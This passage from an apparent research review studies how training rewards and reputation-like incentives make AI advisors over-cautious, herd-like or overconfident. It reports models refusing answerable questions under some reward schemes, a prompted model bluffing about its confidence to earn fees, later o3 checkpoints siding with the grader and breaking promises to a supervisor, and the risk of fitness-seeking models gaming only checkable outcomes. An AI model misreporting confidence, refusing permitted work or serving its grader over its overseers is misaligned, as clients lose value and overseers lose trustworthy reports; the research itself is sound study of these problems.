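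*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the main experiment, ten copies of one model had a correlation of 0.70, which makes them worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Even an unlimited number of copies would be worth no more than that. When the ten copies traded with one another in a simulated market, the market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy working alone.

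Traders in that market could see the price, so some of the agreement might have come from following it. But the correlation was almost as high, at 0.68, when copies of the same model answered separately, which neither reputation nor imitation can explain.

To find the cause, Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same models from successive stages of training. Preference training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70 billion. By the formula, this reduced ten copies of the smaller model from the equivalent of 1.7 independent forecasters to 1.2. A later stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, added 0.03, which was within the margin of error.

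Preference training is therefore the most likely cause of most of the increase. This doesn't rule out an effect from outcome training, because the correlation was already 0.80 when the last stage began and had little room to rise. That stage also didn't train the model to forecast events. Shared data probably accounts for much of the rest. Models from four different developers still had a correlation of 0.40, which Begin and colleagues attribute to knowledge the models share.

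Models' errors may be less correlated on future events than on these questions, which came from a set designed around popular misconceptions. Models that have read the same false claims are especially likely to make the same mistakes on such questions.

Scoring each model separately on outcomes wouldn't remove these shared errors. If two models read the same misleading article and honestly report what it implies, the Brier score penalises each for being wrong but adds no penalty for sharing the error. Using different models helps somewhat, since at a correlation of 0.40 ten forecasters are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing the market's accuracy.

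## What AI advisors learn when only the chosen action's result is seen

A forecasting model is trained on the outcome of every question, but a model trained to recommend actions may get a result only when it recommends an action and the client takes it. This gap in evidence can make the second model too cautious, even if its score matches the client's interests exactly.

Suppose a safe option always pays 0, and a risky one pays +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. The risky option is better, because it earns 0.2 per try on average. A learner that doesn't know this keeps trying the risky option and adding up the results, but switches to the safe option for good if the total ever falls below zero. Call the probability of this *x*. The first try fails with probability 0.4, and the learner quits at once. If the first try succeeds, the total has to fall by one twice before the learner quits,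 and each fall has probability *x*. So

*x* = 0.4 + 0.6*x*²,

and the relevant solution is *x* = 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. Two learners in three abandon the better option permanently, and most of those do so after a single try.

The opposite mistake corrects itself. If the risky option succeeded only 40% of the time, a learner that got lucky at first would keep trying it, but the option's total would eventually fall below zero and the learner would stop.

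Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too. They showed that it biases learners against both risky and new options, which can make people and organisations look averse to risk when they are not. Slower or less precise learning weakens the effect. If the learner in the example quits only when its total reaches −3, it abandons the better option 30% of the time instead of 67%. The drawback is that it loses three units instead of one before giving up on an option that really is bad.

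Even the best possible learning policy doesn't remove the bias. Denrell's *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) showed that a learner with no dislike of risk may come to prefer a sure thing to a gamble with the same average payoff, because it makes sense to stop trying an option that looks bad just to learn more about it. The bias can reverse if the gamble usually pays a little and occasionally loses a lot, since a few tries will then probably make it look better than it is. The same theory implies that people take more risks when they can see what the options they rejected would have paid, as forecasters can.

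### Trying an option less often is enough

A company rarely stops launching new products after a bad start, but it may launch fewer. Denrell (2024) showed in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that launching fewer is enough to produce the bias.

Suppose profits on new products average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 million. A company launches two products. If their average profit is positive, it launches ten more; otherwise it launches one more. It then averages all the results. An early average of plus 10 million will shrink, on average, to about 1.7 million after ten more launches, because the later results outnumber the first two. An early average of minus 10 million will shrink only to about minus 6.7 million after one more. Denrell's formula gives an average final estimate of minus 1.4 million for companies that follow this policy, and about 59% of them conclude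 that new products lose money. A company that launched more products after a bad start than after a good one would tend to overestimate profits.

Bayesian learners, who allow for how little evidence they have, do better, but most still end up too pessimistic. When the noise in each result had the same variance as the options' true values, 53% of Denrell's simulated Bayesian learners finished with a belief below the true average of all options. When the noise had five times that variance, 58% did. The learners' beliefs are still right on average, because the pessimists are less certain than the optimists and their smaller errors balance the optimists' larger ones.

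The hot stove bias doesn't require an evaluator or a wish to look able. An advisor protecting her reputation recommends the safe option even though she knows the risky one is better, while a learner with the bias recommends the safe option because it wrongly believes that option is best. Forgiving the learner's failures wouldn't help unless it also tried the risky option again. People can acquire the bias too, so some human caution that looks like concern for reputation may come from it. Denrell cites field data that finance researchers have used to explain executives' risk-taking in this way.

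### An algorithm that comes to prefer the safe option

Epsilon-greedy, a widely used learning algorithm, records the average payoff of each option and usually picks the one with the best average. In a small share of rounds, called epsilon, it picks at random, so it never drops an option completely. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, proved that it can still learn to avoid risk without being programmed to. They compared a guaranteed payoff with symmetric gambles that have the same average. If epsilon shrinks toward zero slowly enough for the algorithm to keep exploring, the probability that it picks the guaranteed payoff approaches one.

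Suppose the safe option pays 0, the risky one pays +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the algorithm picks at random in one round out of ten. When the risky option's total is above zero, the algorithm picks it 95% of the time, so bad luck soon shows up in the total. When the total is below zero, the algorithm picks it only 5% of the time, so the next result takes 20 rounds on average. Although the two options are equally good, in the long run the risky option's total is above zero in about 19% of rounds.

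Haupt and Narayanan offer two corrections. The first divides each payoff by the square root of the probability of that choice, which gives more weight to results from choices the algorithm was unlikely to make. In the example, a result from an unlikely try then counts about 4.4 times as much as one from a likely try, and the risky option's total is above zero half the time. This correction works for one safe and one risky option if the algorithm explores enough, but it failed in a simulation with a third option. Dividing by the probability itself would make the estimates unbiased, but it overcorrects. The risky option's total would be above zero about 81% of the time, and in their simulation the algorithm became risk-seeking.

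The second correction adds a bonus to each option's estimate, with larger bonuses for options the algorithm has tried less often. With a typical setting, after 1,000 rounds an option tried ten times would get a bonus of 1.66, and one tried 990 times would get 0.17. This restores neutrality among any number of equally good options if the bonus is large enough.

When the risky option is strictly better, epsilon-greedy eventually finds it, unlike the learner that stops trying it. But in a simulation where the risky option's average reward was 0.1 higher, the bias against it lasted a long time. Haupt and Narayanan worry that lenders' algorithms might refuse applicants with more variable credit histories, even when those applicants are as likely to repay as others.

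### What carries over to language models

Developers usually train language models with policy gradients, which don't keep an average for each option. The model chooses at random according to its current probabilities, and the algorithm makes that choice more likely if it scored above a reference level called the baseline and less likely if it scored below. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) sets out the standard update for a learner that chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs.

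Take the first example again, with a baseline of zero. If the model recommends the risky option with probability π, the average push toward it is proportional to

π × (1 − π) × 0.2.

The expected push toward the better option is positive however badly the early tries went, so the model has no false average to correct. But the push weakens as the model recommends the option less, and is 25 times weaker at a probability of 1% than at 50%. A bad start can therefore keep the model cautious for a long time, and training may end before it recovers.

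Some versions of the method may never recover. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) showed that certain more aggressive updates can settle on an inferior action after choosing it enough times in a row, and never try the others again. The baseline also matters, according to *Beyond variance reduction* (2020). A low baseline makes most results look good, so the learner repeats what it has just done, while a high one makes most results look bad, so the learner moves away from what it has just done. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) found that a baseline that tracks the current policy's value can ensure that the learner reaches the best policy. Early commitment isn't always cautious, since a learner can also get stuck on a risky option it happened to try first.

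Group methods such as GRPO compare several answers to the same question, so they need some of those answers to differ. If the model recommends the risky action 1% of the time, only about 8% of eight-answer groups will include that recommendation. In the other 92%, every answer gets the same score for inaction and the model learns nothing from them. Repeated sampling also can't reveal what a rejected action would have done. A company can't both launch a product and cancel it, so the developer needs a simulator or some other source for the missing result. Past records may not include it, because they show sales only for launched products.

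A language model also applies what it learns from one question to others. A failed launch in one industry may make it more cautious about launches in general, though successes elsewhere can reverse this effect.

Developers can encourage exploration by giving extra weight to the best results. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that a sufficiently risk-seeking objective raises the probability of the best answers, even if they start out rare. If the best answers start with a 1% probability and score one point more than the next best, a risk parameter of about 4.6 is enough. The proof assumes that each answer has a fixed score, as in mathematics. When outcomes are uncertain, careless use of the same objective would produce a reckless advisor, because it would favour a gamble between +1 and −1 over a certain 0 whenever the gamble had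 more than about a 1% chance of success.

### The score for doing nothing

A model can become conservative even if it explores everything and estimates every probability correctly. Suppose a developer gives it +1 when a recommended project succeeds, −3 when one fails and 0 when it recommends no action. If a project has probability *p* of success, recommending it earns on average

*p* − 3(1 − *p*),

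which is positive only if *p* is above 75%. This is the cutoff of the advisor who lost three times as much reputation from a failure as she gained from a success. If the client gains as much from a success as it loses from a failure, the right cutoff is 50%. The model still advises against every project between 50% and 75%, however much evidence it has about their true chances.

The penalty for failure and the score for inaction work together:

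| Score for a success | Score for a failure | Score for no action | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| +1 | −3 | 0 | 75% |
| +1 | −9 | 0 | 90% |
| +1 | −1 | +0.5 | 75% |
| +1 | −3 | −1 | 50% |

Paying for inaction can thus have the same effect as punishing failure, and charging for inaction can cancel a harsh penalty.

Most of the relevant research concerns abstention, where a model says "I don't know" instead of answering. Developers penalise wrong answers to discourage models from making things up, so they may want a high cutoff for how confident a model must be before it answers. A high cutoff is conservative only if the penalty exceeds the harm that a wrong answer does to the client. *TIAR* (2026) notes that the common scheme of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer fixes the cutoff at 50%, however hard the questions are. It proposes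 a reward for abstaining that depends on how often the model's attempts at a question succeed.

#### When training overshoots the cutoff

Models don't necessarily settle at the intended cutoff. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that training can push a model toward answering nothing.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4.5, and not answering scores 0. The model should then answer only when its chance of being right is above 82%. It has a 90% chance on half the questions and a 50% chance on the rest. If it answers everything, it loses 0.65 points per question on average. If it answers only the easier half, it earns about 0.23 points per question overall. But if the same part of the model controls whether it answers easy and hard questions, it may first learn to answer fewer of both. Once it rarely answers,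 it gets few results from which to learn the difference between them. Meanwhile, its average score rises from −0.65 toward 0, so the training seems to be working.

Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but Che and colleagues proved that the penalty's effect weakens by the same factor as the reward's. The collapse happens only if answering every question loses points on average and the questions share a limited mechanism for deciding whether to answer. A learner with a separate setting for each question would end up close to the right cutoff.

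The proofs cover simplified models, not ordinary language models, but the experimental results are consistent with them. Within ten training steps, a language model stopped answering questions that it could still solve. In a single run, a larger model with 7 billion parameters eventually started answering again.

GRPO divides by the spread of scores, which made forecasts too extreme and can also cancel the penalty. If only one answer in a group of eight attempts the question, this division gives it an advantage of about +2.6 if it is right and −2.6 if it is wrong, whatever penalty the developer set. The effective cutoff for answering then falls from 82% to 50%, which is too low for the stated stakes.

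Che and colleagues address this by training the model to answer every question and report its confidence, with a combined reward much like Damani and colleagues'. The developer withholds low-confidence answers only when the model is in use. This raised coverage, accuracy and calibration together. Applied to recommendations, it would also let each client choose a confidence cutoff to suit its own stakes.

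#### Training with a verdict nobody can check

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a scheme that always rewards one kind of advice. In one version, a model reviews a short computer program. If it reports a bug, it must give an input that makes the program fail, and it earns *r* only if a test confirms the failure. If it says the program is correct, it earns a smaller reward *b*, whether or not this is true. Approving the program resembles safe advice because it can never visibly fail.

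If the model finds a valid failing input with probability *p* when it looks for one, reporting a bug earns *pr* on average, where *r* is the reward for a confirmed bug. It should keep reporting bugs only if *pr* is greater than *b*, the reward for an approval. One model started with a *p* of 0.735, so *r* had to be more than about 1.36 times *b*.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on two code models, on logic puzzles and on school mathematics, where the model could take a fixed reward for saying "I don't know". No run with *pr* above *b* ended with the model abandoning the verifiable answer, but in most settings, runs with *pr* far enough below *b* did. In school mathematics, abandoning it meant answering at most a fifth of the problems, although before this training the model had been right on about 70% of the problems it answered.

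On one set of logic puzzles, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity could still recover the right answer after the model had stopped giving it, so the model had not simply forgotten the answer. This fits the explanation that training rewarded wrong advice better than the explanation that the model stopped exploring too early and formed a false belief.

Quitting early also deprived the models of practice. On the logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the usual reward with a lottery that gave rewards at random but had the same average reward at the start. With *pr* at 95% of *b*, all four models with the usual reward first became less willing to give the verifiable answer, then recovered and gave it in 68–85% of the relevant cases. Practice had made them good enough at it that it was worth attempting. All four models in the lottery gave up on it, because getting better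 did not increase their reward.

This suggests setting a high reward for the difficult answer at first and lowering it once the model has improved. On harder puzzles, models trained this way gave the verifiable answer in at least 67% of relevant cases, compared with at most 47% for models trained with the lower reward from the start. Setting the reward too high causes the opposite problem. When *pr* was three times *b*, the two code models classified only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct.

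*Abstain-R1* (2026) directly varied the score for inaction. When there was no penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, the model became much more conservative. It was best at declining unanswerable questions, but it also refused many answerable ones, and its accuracy on those fell sharply. A penalty reduced the needless refusals, and a full-point penalty worked better than a half-point one.

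These comparisons isolate the reward as the cause, but the developers knew which questions had answers, so they could tell when an abstention was needless. A real client's advisor often lacks that knowledge. Someone can penalise an advisor in the same way for rejecting a good project only if they know the project would have succeeded.

### Stated penalties and recent failures

Models may not respond to penalties that they learn about only from a prompt. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told leading models the penalty for a wrong answer, let them abstain and asked them to maximise their expected score. They almost never abstained, even when a wrong answer lost them 100 points and answering was worthwhile only with 99% confidence. Once the penalty was high enough, they would have scored better by abstaining on every question. By this test, models that developers had already trained on checkable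 answers were too bold.

Failures in the prompt can have more effect. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in a row. A success earned $1, a failure cost $1 and declining earned nothing. Each model had a 50% chance of being able to complete each contract and saw results only for those it accepted.

At first the models accepted too many contracts because they overestimated their chances. After some failures, several became much less willing to accept, although their stated confidence fell only slightly. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the time, the same rate as a perfect judge of its own ability. Its profits rose, even though it had become no better at telling which contracts it could complete. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit.

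Here, caution after failure corrected an earlier error. The same caution would have hurt the performance of a model that started with accurate confidence and happened to fail on its first contract. But the experiment doesn't show how training on outcomes affects models, because these models responded only to what was in the prompt and their parameters never changed.

Comparisons of existing models don't show a steady drift toward caution. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), most models played fewer poker hands as the cost of entry rose, but they didn't converge on one conservative strategy. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) found no significant change in risk aversion between versions of GPT, while loss aversion fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. These versions differed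 in many ways besides outcome training, so outcome training could still have increased caution if another difference offset its effect.

### Do models prefer inaction in itself?

An advisor may favour inaction regardless of its results. Psychologists call this omission bias when the choice involves harm. To measure it, a researcher has to separate a preference for doing nothing from a preference for what happens if nobody acts.

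*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) did this by describing each dilemma twice. In one example, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend can put it down painlessly. In the first version, the friend waits to be asked, so doing nothing leaves the deer to suffer. In the second, the friend will go ahead unless the driver objects, so doing nothing ends its suffering. If a model answers "no" to both "Will you have your friend do it?" and "Will you stop your friend?", its answers favor inaction both times but conflict on whether the deer should be put down.

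Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) had already used paired descriptions of this kind and found a stronger omission bias in language models than in people. Lee and colleagues point out that the earlier study used only 13 pairs and a few model families, while their own benchmark has 218 pairs. The table shows how often some of the eight models they tested chose inaction for both descriptions in a pair, or action for both.

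| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% |

Larger models in the same family showed less omission bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the least, but largely replaced it with the opposite bias.

These rates overstate how common the bias is in ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which simulated moral philosophers disagreed. The average rate of omission bias was about 30% on the selected dilemmas and 17% on a random sample of all the valid ones. Asking a model to state a moral principle before answering reduced the bias, while asking it to answer first and then argue against its answer increased it. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model may commit to inaction early and then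 use its reasoning to justify that choice.

Evidence on a related bias is weaker. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether models favour an option because it is labelled as the current arrangement or the preselected default. Models judged how likely each option was to be better for the person involved in 32 everyday decisions. The decisions had no switching costs, and the prompts said that the label had been assigned at random. None of the preregistered tests confirmed an effect of either label, though advice from an informed adviser moved the judgments a lot.

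Jhang cautions that this doesn't rule out an effect. The experiment measured judgments about which option was better, so a model could pass it and still recommend the safe option when asked what to do. It also left out omission bias and losses. The random labels removed a sensible reason to favour existing arrangements, which is that somebody may have chosen them for their merits.

Neither experiment can show where a preference for inaction comes from. Models might pick it up from human writing, preference training or outcome rewards, and Lee and colleagues didn't compare stages of training. Researchers could test whether missing results make models conservative by training two copies of one model on the same decisions. One copy would get results only for the actions it recommended, while the other would also learn what the rejected actions would have produced. If only the first became too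 cautious, the missing results would be the likely cause.

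## AI advisors whose future use depends on their record

A consultant protects her reputation because it affects her future fees. The AI models described so far had no such incentive, because developers scored each answer separately and one answer did not affect the reward available for the next. But AI advisors do build up records. Clients stop using an assistant that has let them down, developers replace versions that perform badly, and a training reward can depend on a whole series of interactions. Only some of these pressures change a model's objective, while others just change which models people use.

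### Training, deployment and selection

Training on a series of interactions acts on the model directly. Suppose a model earns +1 when a recommended project succeeds, −1 when one fails and 0 for safe advice. If developers reward each answer separately, it should recommend any project with a better than even chance. Now suppose they add up the rewards over many projects, and a simulated client leaves for good after one failure. If the rest of the relationship is worth 2, a project with probability *p* of success is worth recommending only if

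*p*(1 + 2) − (1 − *p*) ≥ 2,

which means that *p* must be at least 75%. The model doesn't need any idea of its own reputation to learn this cutoff. Present performance affects its future rewards, as it does for Holmstrom's managers, and training strengthens whatever behaviour keeps the client.

A real client's decision to delegate again usually comes after training and does not change the model's parameters. That decision can influence the advice only if the model already aims to be used, or if developers later train it on what clients did. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) studies a feedback process of this kind, in which an agent learns from experience among people how to resolve conflicts between objectives, and its copies inherit what it learned.

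Developers also choose which versions to keep. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares the training of one model to the development of a single organism, and compares evolution to the way developers, consumers and regulators choose which models to use, copy or ban. This selection can make advice more cautious without changing any model. Suppose half of a developer's candidate versions recommend every project with at least a 50% chance of success, and the other half require 75%. The developer tries each version on five projects, with chances of success spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and discards any version that recommended a project that failed. About 24% of the bolder versions survive, compared with 72% of the cautious ones, so three quarters of the survivors are cautious. A developer who instead kept the versions that clients used most might end up with the ones that overstated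 their abilities.

| Pressure | What it changes | When it resembles career concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Reward over a series of interactions | The model's parameters | When today's advice affects later rewards |
| Clients decide whether to delegate again | How much people use the model | When the model already aims to be used |
| Developers keep or replace versions | Which models remain | When the model already aims to be kept |

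*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* proposes estimating how strongly such pressures favour a given pattern of thinking by working out what actions the pattern would produce, then how far those actions would increase the pattern's influence once the model is in use. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that different motives can produce the same behaviour in training and very different results in deployment. For example, one model that passes the developer's test might be cautious because it misjudges risky projects, and another because it aims to stay in use. Better evidence about the projects would correct the first model's advice but not the second's.

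### The Confidence Game

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an advisor that earns a fee each time a client uses it. In its example, a software engineer can write a new feature herself or delegate it to an AI coding agent. With the experiment's numbers, a finished task is worth 1.00 to her. Doing it herself always works but takes 0.50 worth of effort, while the agent charges 0.10 and may fail. She should therefore delegate if the agent has more than a 60% chance of success.

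The agent is the advisor, because it tells her how confident it is, and she is both client and evaluator. Honest advisors always tell the truth, while strategic ones care only about their fees. Advisors also differ in ability. An able one finds 80% of its tasks easy, and a less able one 20%. Either kind has an 85% chance of success on an easy task and a 15% chance on a hard one. The game has two rounds, and each goes as follows:

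1. The advisor privately learns whether the task is easy or hard.
2. It reports high or low confidence.
3. The client delegates the task or does it herself.
4. If she delegates, she pays the fee and sees whether the advisor succeeds. If not, she never finds out how it would have done.
5. She revises her opinion of the advisor's honesty and ability.

In the last round, a strategic advisor has no future fees to protect, so it reports high confidence whatever the task. Honest reporting can't be sustained in the first round either. If the client believed that every advisor told the truth, she would take a high report to mean an easy task and blame any failure on bad luck, since easy tasks sometimes fail. A bluff would then earn the fee at no risk and make the advisor look more able. If half of all advisors are able, a high report would raise her estimate of the chance that this one is able from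 50% to 80%, and a low report would cut it to 20%.

A failure can reveal that an advisor was bluffing only if the client already suspects bluffing. Suppose she thinks that half of advisors are honest, half are able, and strategic ones always report high confidence. After a high report she still delegates, because the task has a 62% chance of success. But if it fails, the probability she assigns to the advisor being honest drops from 50% to 13%, and she won't delegate again. Only honest advisors report low confidence, so after a low report she knows the advisor is honest and will be willing to delegate in the next round.

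A strategic advisor with a hard task can then either bluff, which earns today's fee and leaves a 15% chance of earning the next one, or admit that the task is hard, which loses today's fee but guarantees the next. Bluffing earns more on average if today's fee is worth more than 85% of the next one.

An advisor that values the future more than this still bluffs on about 65% of hard tasks in equilibrium. A low report is evidence of both honesty and low ability. If the advisor bluffed less, the evidence of honesty would be too weak to make up for the evidence of low ability, and the client would stop delegating.

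#### Hiding a likely failure

An advisor that persuades people not to give it a task also prevents them from seeing how it would have done. This gives a strategic advisor a reason to tell the truth about a hard task, but it can also be a reason to lie about an easy one, because easy tasks still fail 15% of the time.

Suppose today's fee has a weight of 5% in the advisor's payoff and the next fee has a weight of 95%. Given the suspicious client's beliefs, a high report on an easy task is worth 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 0.86 fees and a low report is worth 0.95, so the advisor would do better to turn away work it would probably do well.

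This false modesty usually does not occur in equilibrium. An advisor with an easy task gains more from reporting high confidence than one with a hard task, because the advisor with the easy task is more likely to succeed. Some advisors with hard tasks always bluff, so if the client delegates only after high reports, those with easy tasks will report high confidence too. Arghal and colleagues found that false modesty requires a client who thinks most advisors are strategic and who treats a low report as at least as good a sign of an easy task as a high report. Even then, the same advisors bluff on some of their hard tasks.

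Camara and Dupuis's film critic has more reason to hide the result than an advisor that is paid each time it is used. The critic cares only about her reputation and loses nothing when people stay at home, while the advisor loses its fee whenever it talks a client out of using it.

#### What a language model did

To test this, Arghal and colleagues gave the advisor's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In the prompt, they told the model that it was strategic and able, gave its true chance of success, and asked it to maximise its fees over two rounds. The client existed only as a description in the prompt. The researchers varied the client's beliefs and the weight on each round, giving 100 combinations, and collected 3,999 valid first-round reports.

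The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had only a 15% chance of completing, and low confidence on fewer than 2% of the easy tasks. Rewarding the model for being used therefore led it to overclaim, with almost no sign of the caution that the risk of visible failure might cause.

The model still bluffed less than the theory predicts. In cases where the only equilibrium was to bluff every time, it did so 72% of the time. The shortfall came from pessimistic estimates of the client's behaviour, not from honesty. The model also had to estimate what each report would earn, and when those estimates favoured one report, it chose that report 95% of the time. But when the client was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the chance at only 68% on average. When its reputation would have survived a failure, it estimated that it would earn less than half of the next fee.

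Because the model had been told its chances, its false reports weren't honest misjudgements. In a second experiment, the model had to judge its own chances on multiple-choice mathematics questions, which it answered once in the game and once outside it. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82.2% and it got 72.6% right. In the game, its confidence rose to 85.8% while its accuracy fell to 66.5%. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Outside the game, it was on average 28.5 points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, but in the game this difference was only 13.9 points. Arghal and colleagues couldn't identify why the game made the answers less accurate.

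#### What the bluffing costs

With honest advisors, the client gains 0.25 from each easy task she delegates, or 0.125 per task if half of all tasks are easy. When she believes a bluff, she gives up a sure 0.50 for something worth 0.05 on average, so she loses 0.45. If half of advisors are strategic and bluff on 56% of hard tasks in the first round, she loses about 0.063 per task, or half of the gains from delegation. In the last round, strategic advisors bluff on every hard task, and she loses 90% of the gains. Over both rounds, she loses about 70%.

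Arghal and colleagues did this calculation for every set of beliefs in the experiment, using the model's actual reports, and found that a trusting client would lose 68% of the gains on average. About two thirds of that loss comes from the second round, where they assumed constant bluffing without testing it. A client who knew exactly how often strategic advisors bluff could avoid only 29% of the loss. The rest is unavoidable because the client can no longer tell from a high report whether the task is easy.

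These results come from one model prompted to be strategic and maximise fees, so they don't show that training gives models that aim. The exact figures also depend on the prompt. Under another wording, the model bluffed on 86% of hard tasks, and the highest estimate of the client's loss was 85%.

### When a score also decides approval

Developers could discourage overclaiming by scoring the advisor's stated confidence with a proper scoring rule. But the rule no longer guarantees honesty if the stated confidence also determines whether the client lets the advisor act. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) works out how an advisor that values both its score and the client's approval will distort its reports.

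Suppose the client should approve any action with at least a 40% chance of success, and the advisor values approval as much as a 0.09 improvement in its Brier score. Overstating a probability by 0.30 worsens the expected score by 0.30² = 0.09, so the advisor will exaggerate by up to 0.30 to win approval. If the client approves every report of 0.40 or more, advisors with honest estimates as low as 0.10 will claim 0.40. But if she raises the threshold to 0.70, only advisors with honest estimates of 0.40 or more will meet it. She then approves the same actions she would have approved if she had seen their honest estimates.

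Every advisor with an estimate between 0.40 and 0.70 now reports 0.70, so the client makes the right decision without learning how risky the action is. Anyone who needs the actual probability, perhaps to decide how much to spend on a backup plan, is worse off. The client also has to know how much the advisor values approval. If approval is worth more than 0.36 in this example, even an advisor with an estimate slightly below 0.40 would gain by claiming certainty, and no bar can sort the advisors correctly. The model also scores reports about actions the client rejects, although what would have happened may never be known.

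A companion paper, *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026), also lets the advisor choose which action to propose. This gives an honest advisor a reason to be conservative. Suppose a client approves only actions that the advisor is at least 90% confident will work. The best way to fix some software might be a redesign with a 70% chance of working, but a small patch with a 95% chance would meet the client's threshold. If the penalty for overclaiming is high and the advisor values acting without supervision, it will propose the patch. Its advice is then too cautious, even though its stated confidence is accurate and it has no reputation to protect.

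In that paper's experiment, a program generated several answers from a language model and kept the one that scored best. Lovén and colleagues tested five hypotheses. The results from 540 configurations supported all five, and the researchers replicated the findings in two more families of models. The incentive worked by selecting among answers, since keeping the best one doesn't change the model's parameters.

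### Advisors that learn from the client's response

An advisor trained by reinforcement must learn which messages work, and it may never reach an equilibrium. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) study an advisor that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each message in each state. Its reward depends on what the client does, not on its reputation. The client always knows the advisor's current strategy and chooses her best response.

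Suppose the messages mean nothing at first, so the client ignores them and always chooses a middling action. By chance, the advisor starts to send one message slightly more often when the state is high. The client responds with a slightly higher action, which suits them both when the state is high. The advisor therefore learns to send the message more often in high states, and it gradually comes to mean that the state is high. With shared interests and 21 possible states, the theory guarantees that any stable result is worth at least 98% as much as full information. All 1,000 simulated runs that began with meaningless messages reached that level.

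When the advisor wants a higher action than the client does, no equilibrium is stable. In low states, the advisor learns to use messages that normally indicate a slightly higher state. The client adjusts, and the advisor changes its messages again. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, similar adjustments between a forecaster and an evaluator ended in vague forecasts. Here the adjustments never end, but the client keeps up with them, so she still learns a lot from the messages. In the simulations, both parties did better than in the best equilibrium.

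An equilibrium with vague or meaningless advice therefore poorly predicts what this kind of learner will say. The result doesn't show that learning would also cure reputational herding, because the advisor's rewards depended on the client's actions and not on her opinion of its ability. Calvano and colleagues also expect less informative messages if the client learns more slowly than the advisor, as a person using a frequently updated AI system might.

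### Models that side with their grader

During training, the evaluator is the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training teaches a model reward-seeking, which means doing what it thinks the grader rewards even when its users or developers want something else.

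A model that serves its users and one that serves its grader will behave the same way as long as the users and the grader want the same thing. To separate the two, the researchers trained copies of a model on invented documents about what each party prefers. For example, in one copy's documents, the grader favoured single quotation marks in computer code and the developer's leadership favoured double ones. A second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy adopts the style its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader's preferences.

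The researchers applied this test to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more on average, though the trend was weak or uncertain on some tasks. The model's choices changed much less when the conflict was between other parties, such as users and leadership.

They then tested honesty by requiring a model to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a tool it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

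| What the documents said about the grader | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| It rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| It rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

In both conditions, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late version's honesty therefore depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result.

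If this tendency extends to advice, what a model has learned about graders' preferences could affect its advice as much as an evaluator's way of judging mistakes affects a human advisor's. A model might repeat the consensus if it had learned that graders prefer familiar answers, report its honest probability if it had learned that they use a proper scoring rule, or exaggerate if it had learned that they favor originality. It could carry these habits into conversations with clients, where its assumptions about the grader might be wrong.

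Højmark and colleagues didn't test for herding or conservative advice. Their experiments covered coding and honesty, not forecasts or recommendations, and no model had a consensus to follow. The models also responded to a grader's stated preference for one kind of behaviour, which is different from trying to look competent. The same method could test for herding if one copy of a model learned that graders reward agreement with the consensus while users want independent forecasts, and another copy learned the reverse.

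Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the reasons to expect reward-seeking also apply to other aims that would help a model do well in selection. Of these, the aim of remaining in use would be closest to a human advisor's career concerns. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the main near-term danger as such models trying to perform well only in ways that people can check. Such an advisor might take great care over the projects it recommends, because their results will be known, and much less care over whether the projects it rejects would have succeeded.

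## Changing how advisors are evaluated

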